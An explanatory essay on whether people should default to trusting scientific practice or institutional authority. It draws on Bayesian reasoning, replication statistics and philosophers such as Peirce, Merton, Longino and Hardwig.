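# Is Scientific Practice a Better Default Than Institutional Belief?

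## What is being compared, and what would make one default better?

People get most of what they know about medicine, history or the climate from other people, and few can check it themselves. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge through one another, asks when such trust is reasonable. A very old policy is to trust institutions that hold official authority, such as a church, a ministry or a professional college. A newer one, adopted by the scientific societies of the seventeenth century, is to trust claims that other people can test and have some reason to challenge. The two policies often agree, since health agencies, for example, employ scientists and draw on published research. But they sometimes disagree, and someone without time to investigate still has to start from one or the other.

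### Starting probabilities

A default prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence for it, knowing only what kind of claim it is and where it comes from. A pair of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates this. In the first, a fan who missed last night's game hears that the home team won from a friend who follows the sport closely and is usually right about it. In the second, the fan hears the same claim from a stranger and has less reason to believe it. The fan might give the friend's report a probability of 95% and the stranger's 80%.

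Philosophers disagree about whether a source has to earn this trust. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot themselves rest on someone's word. Non-reductionists hold that people are entitled to believe what they hear unless something counts against it. Reductionism has difficulty explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionism seems to permit gullibility, such as believing a random blogger merely because nothing counts against the blogger.

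Comparing science with institutions does not require settling this debate. Someone with a presumptive right to believe both a journal and a ministry still has to choose when the two conflict, and each one's track record then matters on either theory. But the debate does include one relevant argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, that testimony is too mixed a category to have a single level of reliability. Friends, for example, are very reliable about what music they like and often less reliable about politics. So a default prior has to be set for a kind of claim from a kind of source, and "science" and "institutions" are both too broad to have just one.

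The starting point matters because new evidence multiplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a form that suits mental arithmetic. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then says:

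$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Three people see evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The first starts at even odds and ends at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The second starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and ends at 4 to 9, about 31%. The third starts at 90% (9 to 1) and ends at 36 to 1, about 97%. All three read the evidence correctly and agree on its strength, so their conclusions differ only because their starting probabilities did.

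In the standard illustration, a medical test flags 80% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 20% of people who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. If one patient in ten has the disease, a patient who tests positive has a 31% chance of being ill. A doctor who says 80% has ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. A default prior plays the same role as the disease's prevalence, because it is an estimate of how common true claims are among claims of this sort from this source. A reader who ignores it makes the same mistake as the doctor.

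### Scientific practice and institutional belief

Scientific practice here means publishing methods and results so that others can test, repeat and criticise them, and the habit of doing that checking. The sociologist Robert Merton called the critical part of this habit organised scepticism. The early Royal Society in London, which chose the motto *Nullius in verba* (roughly "take nobody's word for it"), is a clear example. From 1660 its Fellows met to observe, run experiments, argue about the outcomes and eventually publish them. By 1662 they had appointed Robert Hooke as Curator of Experiments, and in 1665 their secretary, Henry Oldenburg, founded a journal.

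Genome-wide association studies are a modern example. They search the whole genome for variants associated with a disease, and a search that wide will turn up many matches by chance. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which the US Congress requested, describes how researchers in this area responded by adopting strict thresholds to account for the number of tests, pooling their samples in large international consortia, sharing data and tools, and making independent replication a norm.

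Institutional belief is a position that an organisation holds and asserts, and that people accept because of the organisation's standing. A clear example is the Catholic Church's doctrine that the pope is infallible when he formally defines a teaching. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a more ordinary example in *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press. A university's philosophy department tells the administration that Jane Smith is the best remaining applicant for its graduate programme. The administrators cannot judge philosophers, so they take the department's word. However, no member of the department thinks Smith is the best applicant. They all think she is the one the administration is most likely to approve, and they have agreed to present her as the best as the department's position.

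Some philosophers say that for a group to believe something is for its members to jointly agree to it as the group's position. Lackey objects that this account does not distinguish belief from lying. In her lightly fictionalised version of a real case, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris accepts that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer, but the board adopts the opposite as its official position because of the money at stake. The directors jointly agree to that position and defend it in public, so the account counts it as the company's belief, yet the natural description is that the company is lying. The objection seems right as a point about the word "belief". But a listener cannot tell an honest official position from a dishonest one by the institution's standing alone, because both can come in the same words on the same letterhead.

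The two categories differ in why the listener accepts a claim, not in whether an individual or an organisation makes it. The Royal Society is an organisation, and a lone professor who expects deference is asking for institutional trust. Some cases are therefore mixed, most commonly when a health agency reports a research consensus. The National Academies mention two such bodies in the United States, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the Preventive Services Task Force, which follow the research on a topic and periodically update their reviews of it. When such an agency announces that the studies agree, the claim about health rests on the studies, but the claim that they agree and have been summarised fairly rests on the agency, at least until somebody checks the review. The agency's advice about what to do also involves judgements about costs and about which risks are worth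 taking.

### Finding, replicated finding, consensus

People say "science says" about claims with very different levels of support. A single finding is a result that one study has reported and nobody else has yet tested. A replicated finding has held up when others asked the same question with new or independent data. A scientific consensus exists when nearly all competent researchers in a field agree that a claim is established. According to the National Academies, a finding moves toward consensus as other researchers test it, work out where it stops holding, and extend or revise theory to fit it. Most new results never complete this process. The National Academies therefore advise the public against basing a serious decision on one study, however promising, and against treating one new contrary study as refuting a conclusion that many lines of evidence support.

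An episode from the history of physics shows that a verdict that holds at one level can fail badly at another. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) describes how William Henry Bragg argued, in papers from 1907 to 1912, that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* that the experimental proof for gamma rays carried over "almost surely" to X-rays. He was wrong about both. He also knew that the evidence was going against him, because Charles Barkla's scattering experiments already favoured a wave theory and the two men were arguing about it in the same journal. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory only the best model available for the time being. An experiment in 1912 settled the matter by showing that crystals diffract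 X-rays, which could not happen if X-rays were particles of Bragg's kind.

Someone who read only Bragg in 1908 would have formed a false belief about X-rays. But it would have been a worse mistake to learn in 1912 that Bragg's papers were false and conclude that physicists did not know what they were talking about, since most of the field had found the theory implausible from the start. Likewise, today's consensus that X-rays are a form of light does not make what any one physicist published about them in 1907 more credible. Even the majority view that year, that X-rays were pulses in an all-pervading aether, was only partly right, because there is no aether. That view was the leading theory, but physicists still disputed it, so it was well short of a consensus.

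Dang and Bright don't think Bragg did anything improper. In their view, a journal article is a contribution to an argument among specialists, and a field does better in the long run if people may publish ideas that are probably false. Statements that scientists address to governments, such as the assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, must meet a stricter standard. A layperson who read only specialist journals would correctly conclude that scientists often report falsehoods there, but would be wrong to assume the same of the reports. Bragg is a single case, chosen because it suited Dang and Bright's argument, so we can't use it to estimate how often journal articles and public statements differ in reliability. It does show that we can't simply infer the reliability of one from the other. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the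 social and behavioural sciences*, found that about half of the papers they retested held up, but this result concerns single findings and leaves open how reliable consensuses are.

A fair comparison between science and institutions uses claims that have been through a similar amount of work. An agency's considered guidance should be more reliable than last week's most surprising study, just as a settled scientific consensus should be more reliable than an official's first remarks in a crisis. The comparison also has to be limited to questions where somebody can eventually find out who was right, which excludes much of what churches teach.

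### Three ways to check a result

The technical meaning of "replicated" is narrower than its everyday meaning. The most careful recent definitions come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large programme that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science sets them out in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), where it acknowledges that researchers, including its own staff, had used the words inconsistently for years.

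Suppose a team surveys a thousand adults and reports that people who sleep less earn less. A second team tests reproducibility by running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gets the same number. A third team tests robustness by analysing the same data in another defensible way, perhaps by adjusting for age or treating shift workers separately. A fourth team tests replicability by studying the same question with data the first team didn't use, which Tyner and colleagues say can be new or existing. SCORE uses "repeatability" as the umbrella term for all three properties.

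A result can pass one check and fail another. If the first team's code contains an error, a second team running the same code will get the same wrong answer, so a perfectly reproducible result can still be false. According to the Center for Open Science, successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication. Reproduction catches slips and missing information, robustness testing catches results that depend on one analyst's choices, and only replication can expose a fluke in the original sample.

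Replication is also uncertain, because no two studies are exactly alike. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama in its materials. A team repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and researchers can get that wrong. A failed replication may therefore mean that the first result was false, that the second study tested something slightly different, or that it missed a real effect by chance. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, since both studies can share a flaw.

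### What "better" could mean

The most obvious standard is being right more often. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a version of this standard in *Foundations of social epistemics* (Goldman, 1987), arguing that people should judge social practices by their tendency to produce true belief. He rejected agreement and expert opinion as alternative standards. Being right more often bears most directly on a default prior, which is a guess at how often a source's claims are true. But a source can score very well by asserting only what everybody already knows, so a fair count has to compare claims of similar difficulty.

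A second standard is that confidence should match accuracy. Forecasters call this calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The National Academies hold that scientific forecasts of natural hazards must be stated as probabilities, calibrated against past observations and tested against future ones. People can adopt a calibrated source's stated confidence as their own, which saves them a lot of work.

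The third standard is speed of correction. Physicists took about five years to reject Bragg's particles, and his opponents published against him throughout. Speed is useful only if the corrections are right. A source that dropped a sound conclusion every time a contrary study appeared would revise its conclusions quickly and be wrong more often as a result.

One source need not be better on accuracy, calibration and speed of correction all at once. Imagine a ministry that issues 100 statements and presents them all as certain, when 90 are true. A research field publishes 100 findings on questions of similar difficulty and gives each a confidence of 60%, and 60 are true. The ministry is right more often, but the field is better calibrated. Suppose also that researchers find and retract most of the field's 40 errors within five years, while the ministry leaves its 10 uncorrected for a generation.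 Anyone who knows the ministry's record can allow for its overconfidence by giving each statement a confidence of 90%. They can't make up for the slow correction in the same way, because the record doesn't show which 10 statements are false.

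## Why might open testing deserve more trust than authority?

Whether a source corrects its errors depends a good deal on how the people behind it formed their beliefs. *The Fixation of Belief*, an 1877 paper by the American philosopher Charles Peirce, compared four ways of settling an opinion and argued that only one, the method of science, can keep a whole community in agreement. Most later arguments for trusting open testing over authority either build on Peirce's argument or try to correct its flaws.

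### Four ways to settle a belief

Peirce starts with doubt and takes up truth later. He describes doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm state and a habit that guides what they do. Inquiry is the struggle to get from doubt to belief, and it stops as soon as someone has a firm opinion, true or false. So Peirce first asks whether the beliefs a method produces will stay settled. This test is generous to the alternatives to science, because it doesn't assume that people ought to want what science offers.

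The simplest method is tenacity, which means picking an answer, repeating it and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce refuses to call the method irrational, since it can bring great peace of mind. But he objects that it won't last, because people find that others disagree with them, and sooner or later it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

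The problem then is to settle belief for a whole community, and authority is the obvious way to do it. An institution teaches the correct doctrines to the young, repeats them to everybody else, and punishes anyone who teaches the opposite. Peirce's main example is Rome, from its early kings to the pope of his own day, but he expects to find traces of the method wherever an aristocracy or a guild has interests that depend on certain propositions. He credits authority with an "immeasurable mental and moral superiority" to tenacity. Societies that used it put up the great buildings of Egypt, Siam and Europe, and some of their faiths have lasted longer than anything except the geological epochs. Their creeds change, but too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. He says there may be no better method for most people.

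Peirce thinks authority fails because no institution can regulate opinions on every subject. It regulates the important ones and leaves people to form the rest. This does no harm as long as people don't let one opinion influence another, but a few of them do. They also learn that people in other countries and other centuries have held very different doctrines, and realise that they would hold those doctrines too if they had grown up there. They can find no reason to rank their own views higher, so they begin to doubt them.

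The third method drops the coercion. People talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Somebody else might prefer Kepler's early scheme, which fitted the spheres around the regular solids. Peirce compares this method to the development of taste, which follows fashion. He notes that metaphysicians have swung between materialism and its opposite since antiquity without agreeing.

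In each of these methods, something other than the facts fixes belief, whether one person's will, a government's will or the mood of the age. Peirce wants a method that makes belief depend on an "external permanency", meaning something our thinking has no effect on. The method of science rests on the assumption that there are real things whose properties don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that these things affect everyone's senses according to regular laws. If so, anyone with enough experience who reasons about it enough will reach the same conclusion. Two people who disagree about whether a spinning copper disk will stop between the poles of a magnet can spin one and see, while two people who disagree because their churches do have no comparable test.

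Peirce admits that he can't use the scientific method to prove that real things exist. He replies that practising the other methods leads people to doubt them, while practising science doesn't, and that anyone bothered by two conflicting statements already assumes there is something that one of them should conform to. He also notes that science is the only one of the four methods that people can get wrong. Under the method of authority, persecution is the right way to protect a doctrine if the state thinks it is, because the state's opinion is the only test. A scientist's rules of inference, however, may turn out to be bad on further investigation.

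Peirce's case for science is in tension with his claim that authority "will always govern the mass of mankind". By his own account, authority settles most people's beliefs well enough, and the doubts that undermine it trouble only a reflective minority. To recommend science more widely, he has to appeal, near the end, to people's wish that their opinions should agree with the facts, the aim he set aside at the beginning.

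Anyone looking for a default prior already has that wish, though, and can take from Peirce a test for any source, which is whether the people making a claim would have said something else if the facts had been different. If a church would proclaim a doctrine with the same probability whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio of the proclamation is 1, and hearing it should leave the odds unchanged. If a drug regulator warns about most dangerous drugs and few safe ones, its warning is evidence, just as a positive result on a good medical test is. Peirce's objection therefore applies in full to the church and hardly at all to the regulator, although both are institutions that expect people to take their word.

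### What keeps scientists checking

Peirce says little about why scientists would keep to such a laborious method when they have as much pride to protect as clergy do. Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, attributed this to the rules of the profession. He was writing when Nazi physicists were dividing science into Aryan and non-Aryan. He inferred the rules from scientists' habits and writings, and from their indignation when somebody broke one.

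Merton described four norms of science, including universalism, communism and disinterestedness. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Merton remarks that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia that a chemist of Jewish descent invented. Under what he called communism, findings belong to everybody and the discoverer keeps only the credit, so secrecy breaks the rules. Disinterestedness does not require scientists to be selfless. Merton saw no good evidence that they are more honest than other people, and he attributed what he took to be the near absence of fraud to policing by fellow experts, who can check the results. He also thought that scientists have fewer chances than doctors and lawyers to exploit a layperson's ignorance, because their main audience is each other.

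The fourth norm is organised scepticism. Scientists suspend judgement for a time and examine beliefs by the standards of logic and observation. Merton calls this a mandate of science as an institution as well as of its methods, so it is part of a scientist's job and not a matter of temperament. A referee who approves a friend's paper without scrutiny has neglected a duty, whereas a parishioner who demands evidence for a doctrine may be committing an offence. Scientists also ignore the line that other institutions draw between what people must respect and what they may analyse. Merton thought churches, governments and business interests resent science for this reason, often before any finding has contradicted them. They vaguely fear that scepticism will upset the distribution of power.

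Scientists can hold norms without following them. Merton gives no count of frauds, and he describes one spectacular breach himself. After ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a wartime manifesto in 1914, researchers on both sides accused enemy colleagues of dishonesty and incompetence. He answers that the accusers were still appealing to universalism, since national bias is a fault only by that standard. This is good evidence that scientists profess the norm, but weak evidence that they follow it. He also saw that scientists' policing of one another mostly protects other experts. Laypeople often can't tell a real scientific claim from a spurious one, and totalitarian race theorists were already exploiting that by presenting their doctrines as science.

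Merton writes as if evidence, once scientists have examined it properly, will tell them what to conclude. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), denies that it can do so unaided. The data may consist of a correlation while the hypothesis asserts a cause, and a researcher gets from one to the other only with the help of background assumptions. Two researchers with different assumptions can take the same data as support for different hypotheses. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, probably nobody will notice it. Criticism therefore has to come from people with other points of view, and Longino sets four conditions for it to do any good:

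1. The community has publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. It takes the criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response. Tolerating dissent is not enough.
3. Its members share public standards that make a criticism relevant, and those standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power or from shutting dissenters out.

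Longino adds that the fourth condition still allows a person's training and past record to affect how much say they have on a given matter. The historian Naomi Oreskes later used this account to defend trust in scientific consensus.

Research fields and ministries can both fail Longino's conditions. A ministry that holds a public consultation, prints the objections and then adopts its original draft every time meets the first condition but fails the second. A field in which a few senior professors control the journals and the grants fails the fourth. The list doesn't mention laboratories or universities, and a conscientious health agency could satisfy it better than a bad academic specialty does.

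### Knowledge without taking anyone's word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, defines science more simply, as generalisations that anybody could test by a new experiment without trusting an authority. He imagines a police commissioner who tells a friend, in confidence, that a certain man runs the city's organised crime. The friend would be foolish to insult the man, because the commissioner's word is strong evidence. But no court will convict on it, and it isn't scientific knowledge, since nobody else can check it. The same is true of much of history. People have good reason to believe that Alexander the Great existed, but they depend on the word of writers such as Plutarch.

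On this view, science is a protected set of especially reliable beliefs, and many beliefs outside it are still worth holding. An institution's claim can deserve a high probability without ever becoming part of that set. People who quote the definition against institutions tend to miss this important concession.

Yudkowsky thinks societies choose the boundary for its effects, as they choose the rules of evidence in court, and his reason for the court's rule applies to institutions generally. If a commissioner's word were enough to put people in prison, the first prisoners might nearly all be guilty. Over time, however, the power would attract people who wanted to abuse it, and the share of innocent prisoners would rise. This argument, which has no counterpart in Peirce, implies that a good record officials earned while others could challenge them is poor evidence of how they will do once nobody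 can.

In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky compares scientific practice to a ratchet that advances knowledge without making individual scientists very rational. It moves forward a notch so long as most scientists can eventually accept unmistakable experimental evidence, even if the field has to wait for a generation of elders to die. That is enough to sustain a civilisation over centuries, but too slow to be much help to a patient choosing a treatment this year.

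### How much scientists take on trust

The phrase "anybody could test" is the weak point, and the philosopher John Hardwig challenged that idea in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but he had evidence for neither. After struggling with first-year calculus, he doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He had only good reasons to think that other people had good reasons. He argued that scientists are mostly in the same position. They repeat one another's experiments only when the result matters and looks suspicious, and most of their footnotes to earlier work are appeals to authority.

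Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s on short-lived "charmed" particles. It has 99 authors and is less than four pages long. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then split into five groups and went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. One group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

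Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows them. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects the premise that this dependence leaves them without evidence. The definition of a likelihood ratio supports Almassi's view. If a competent physicist is more likely to report a result when it is true than when it is false, the report is evidence for the result, even for someone who can't understand any of it.

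Hardwig refuted the idea that scientists personally verify what they believe, but he didn't show that they are no better off than people who believe a ministry because it is the ministry. Bugg expected another group to measure the particles better within three years, using a different technique. So although nobody was going to repeat the experiment, a serious error in it would probably have come to light. Hardwig himself says that bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between experts and laypeople, because peers can test each other's arguments and will catch the culprits.

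In a reply titled *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that scientists don't need to trust each other. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this sense. Ty Cobb, who has the best career average Machery cites, got a hit in fewer than four out of ten attempts, so a manager who trusted him to hit would have been wrong most of the time but still right to play him. Similarly, a researcher can build on a colleague's analysis while suspending judgement about it and checking it where possible.

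Machery concedes that scientists typically trust their collaborators, and notes that investigations of fraud have found that the collaborators rarely checked the data. So he has shown that science could run on less trust than it does, but anyone judging published results needs to know how much checking went into them.

The Royal Society's own history raises a related difficulty for its motto about taking nobody's word. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, examine how Robert Boyle, one of the Society's leading members, convinced people of what had happened inside his air-pump, a glass vessel from which a piston drew out the air. The machine was expensive, hard to work and prone to leaks, so few people could see for themselves. Boyle increased the number of witnesses by running trials before an audience, and the Society's procedure was for some of those present to sign a record.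 For important trials he named the distinguished witnesses, and Shapin and Schaffer observe that Oxford professors counted as more reliable than Oxfordshire peasants.

Boyle also published enough detail for others to build a pump and repeat the trials, but hardly anybody did. More than eight years after the first series, he admitted that there had been few successful replications, and by the mid-1670s he doubted that anyone would ever repeat many of his experiments. He relied mostly on what Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing. He wrote long, detailed reports, with realistic engravings and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could picture the experiments vividly enough to feel no need to repeat them.

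Boyle himself complained about the lack of replications, so it is hard to dispute that early experimental science persuaded people through testimony. Social rank also affected whose testimony counted. But the witnesses vouched only that a particular thing had happened in a particular vessel on a particular day, and Boyle treated the explanation as at best probable and open to revision, whereas bishops who sign a creed vouch for the doctrine itself. Boyle's reports also reached people who wanted him to be wrong. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that the vessel was never empty, used the vessel's leaks to argue against him. Hobbes also attacked the Society's claim that its meeting room was a public place, in effect accusing it of failing to meet its own standard.

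### Partisans and privileges

The sociologist Ian Mitroff questioned whether scientists follow Merton's norms even as ideals. Over three and a half years during the Apollo missions, he interviewed 42 prominent scientists who were studying the lunar rocks, and published the results in 1974. The colleagues they considered most committed to their own theories were also among those they considered most outstanding.

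Mitroff proposed that each norm has an opposite that scientists also follow. Under these opposing norms, scientists judge work partly by who did it, keep findings secret until their priority is safe, and serve the interests of their own group. He paired organised scepticism with organised dogmatism, under which scientists are fully convinced of their own findings and doubt everyone else's. He thought science needs both sets of norms, so he didn't regard the opposing ones as corruption. Someone who dropped a theory at the first contrary result would never discover whether it was any good.

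We can't infer how common these attitudes are from forty-two eminent people on one extraordinary project. If they are very common, Merton's picture of the scientist looks naive. That weakens the case for open testing less, because dogmatists who doubt everyone else's findings still scrutinize them, provided that the dogmatists don't all belong to the same camp. Bragg and Barkla were hardly neutral about X-rays, yet readers learned from their quarrel in print that the particle theory had serious problems. Secrecy is more damaging than dogmatism because it keeps rivals from checking anything.

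The philosopher Paul Feyerabend drew the most radical conclusion, arguing in *Against Method* (1975) and *Science in a Free Society* (1978) that democracies should separate science from the state, as they had separated the church. In his view, scientists, including Galileo, had made progress by breaking every rule of method that philosophers proposed, so they could not claim privileged standing because of a special method. Their results could justify that standing, he said, only if no other tradition had produced anything comparable and science owed its successes to nobody else, and he thought no one had shown either. He wanted ordinary citizens to supervise experts, much as juries assess expert witnesses.

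Feyerabend's best example is a statement against astrology that 186 scientists, 18 of them Nobel laureates, published in 1975. He did not defend astrology as astrologers practise it, but he reported that some of the laureates declined BBC interviews, saying they had never studied the subject. These laureates were right about astrology, and better informed people could have given good reasons for rejecting it. But the laureates offered the public their standing instead, which is institutional belief even though everyone who signed the statement was a scientist.

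Much of Feyerabend's argument is about power over schools, budgets and medical licences. Someone can give a claim a probability of 99% and still deny its supporters the right to impose it on anyone, so much of his case can stand without affecting default priors. His demand that the results of science be compared with those of its competitors does affect them, and it is fair. Peirce and Merton don't meet this demand, because neither counted how often scientists and their competitors turned out to be right. Feyerabend's remedy is more outside criticism of experts, which is close to what Longino asks for.

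### Are a few rivals enough?

Defenders of open testing can require only that some rivals be able to check a claim, rather than that anyone could. Another large team could check the 99 physicists' work. Boyle needed only a few hostile readers with the money to build a pump. Mitroff's partisans do no harm if they belong to competing camps. This weaker requirement answers much of the criticism, but only if the rivals have access to the methods and data, gain something by exposing a mistake, and actually look for one.

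Some invented figures show how much depends on the looking. Suppose a claim is false, and that each rival has a 20% chance of examining it closely and, after examining it, a 50% chance of finding the error. Each rival then has a 10% chance of exposing it. With one rival, the error survives 90% of the time. With ten rivals working independently it survives with probability

$$(1 - 0.2 \times 0.5)^{10} = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

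If true claims always survive, the fact that none of the ten rivals has found an error has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, which raises a claim's probability from 50% to about 74%. A single rival's failure to find an error has a ratio of only 1/0.9 and raises the probability to about 53%. If the ten rivals each examine only 2% of claims instead of 20%, an error survives about 90% of the time, and their combined failure to find one is no stronger evidence than the single rival's. This matters because researchers seldom repeat each other's studies, and being open to attack adds very little support to a claim that nobody has tried to attack.

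The calculation also assumes that the rivals don't all miss the same thing. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who bring different perspectives, and argues that both kinds of independence make a group less prone to error. Ten teams may decide separately and still have learned the same techniques from the same teachers. If the mistake lies in an assumption they all share, none of them can find it, and the likelihood ratio of their silence is 1 however many teams there are. Longino raises the same worry about invisible assumptions.

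A claim deserves more trust when capable people with a motive to refute it have tried and failed. Publication in a journal only makes such attempts possible. Institutions outside science can also earn some of this trust, as a finance ministry does when it publishes its economic model so that opposition economists can look for flaws in it. However qualified its staff are, a company laboratory doesn't earn this trust if it keeps its data private.

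### A difference of kind or of degree?

As Peirce describes them, authority and science differ in kind. Under pure authority, the institution's opinion determines whether a belief is correct, so nothing outside the institution can count against that opinion. The doctrine of papal infallibility comes close to this, because a Catholic who says the pope erred in formally defining a teaching is rejecting the doctrine, not just correcting a mistake. Under pure science, an observation that anyone suitably equipped could make might prove the most eminent person in the field wrong.

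Few of the sources people consult rely purely on open testing or purely on authority. A health agency that publishes and revises its evidence reviews is checking its claims against the same facts as the researchers it cites, while a specialty whose leaders ignore their critics relies partly on authority. In practice, then, institutions and scientists differ in degree, according to how easily an informed opponent could show that a claim was wrong and whether the people who made it would then change their minds. Research fields probably do better on this than most ministries, since scientists normally have to describe their methods to get a paper published, while ministers can issue statements without doing so. But this generalisation has many exceptions, and a reader who knows the particular agency or field should rely on that knowledge instead.

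Peirce's argument for scientific testing concerns the long run. He says that people will reach the one true conclusion if they have enough experience and reason about it enough, but he doesn't say when. A method that is certain to reach the truth eventually can still give wrong answers for most of the time before then. Peirce says Kepler tried twenty-two hypotheses about the path of Mars before he found the right one, though he uses the example to make a different point. Kepler tested his hypotheses against the planet's recorded positions, as the method requires, yet someone who believed each one in turn would have been wrong twenty-two times out of twenty-three.

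## How much should a replication change what we believe?

Each of Kepler's twenty-three hypotheses had 1-to-22 odds of being true, but he could recognise the wrong ones. Most researchers have noisier tests, which sometimes pass a false hypothesis and sometimes reject a true one. Someone who hears only that a hypothesis passed has to ask how many false ones would also have passed.

### The arithmetic of a positive finding

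The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, answered this question for whole fields of research with a formula. Its first input is the prior odds, R, or the number of true hypotheses a field tests for each false one. The second is the statistical power of the studies, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The third is the false-positive rate, the probability that a study reports an effect when there is none. Most fields set this rate at 5% by calling a result "statistically significant" only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

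Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so that R is 1 to 10. With a power of 0.8, its studies detect 80 of the 100 true effects. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also report 50 effects that don't exist. The field therefore publishes 130 positive findings, and 80 of them, or 62%, are true. In general:

$$\text{probability that a positive finding is true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \text{false-positive rate}}$$

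Under Bayes's rule, a positive result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the power divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, so prior odds of 1 to 10 become 1.6 to 1.

Suppose a second team repeats all 130 studies with new data and the same power. It confirms 64 of the 80 true findings and, on average, 2.5 of the 50 false ones, so a finding that replicates has a 96% chance of being true. Of the 63.5 findings that fail to replicate, 16, or 25%, are real effects that the second team missed. One replication therefore separates findings that were equally likely to be true into a group that people can mostly rely on and a group that is mostly wrong.

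Small studies do much worse. If the power is only 0.2, the field detects 20 of the 100 true effects and still reports 50 false ones.

| | Power 0.8 | Power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive study | 62% | 29% |
| Followed by a successful replication | 96% | 62% |
| Followed by a failed replication | 25% | 25% |

Two successes at low power provide exactly as much evidence as one at high power, because each low-power success has a likelihood ratio of 4, and 4 times 4 is 16, the ratio for one high-power success. The figures in the bottom row match because a true effect produces one success and one failure with the same probability, 0.8 times 0.2, in both columns. But the failure lowers the probability that a well-powered finding is true by 37 percentage points, and lowers it by only 4 for a low-powered finding.

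The original study is often small and the replication large. If the first has a power of 0.2 and the second 0.8, a successful replication raises the probability that the effect is real from 29% to 86%, and a failed one lowers it to 8%. The order of the two studies makes no difference, since the calculation multiplies their evidence together, but people tend to treat the first study as the established result and the second as a challenge to it. In *How is statistics relevant to scientific discovery?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) recommends countering this habit with a "time-reversal heuristic", in which the reader imagines that the large, careful study came first and found nothing, and that a small one then reported an effect.

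Low prior odds can outweigh a significant result. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a result that just reaches significance makes a variant twelve times as likely to be one of the ten, but the probability is still only about 0.1%.

Ioannidis wrote that "It can be proven that most claimed research findings are false", but only his formula can be proved. The conclusion depends on the numbers that go into it, which he chose by judgement. He gives a positive result from a large, well-run clinical trial an 85% chance of being true, assuming that half the treatments that reach such trials work. For exploratory studies of disease in populations, he assumes prior odds of 1 to 10 and substantial bias, and gets about 20% even when the studies are large. Bias here means anything in the design, analysis or reporting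 that turns what should have been a negative result into a positive one. If researchers in the field above convert 10% of their would-be negatives, they report 145 false effects alongside 82 true ones, and the probability that a positive result is true drops from 62% to 36%.

### How a little replication helps

Ioannidis also noticed that competition makes an isolated finding less credible. If ten teams test the same false hypothesis, there are ten chances for a positive result to occur by luck. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and a power of 0.8, a hypothesis confirmed by at least one of the ten teams has only a 20% chance of being true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended the calculation to several positive results. If at least three of the ten teams get one, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises to 90%, or 74% if the power is only 0.2. The proportion of positive results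 needed falls as studies accumulate. At the same prior odds, a 70% probability requires three positive results from ten studies but only six from fifty.

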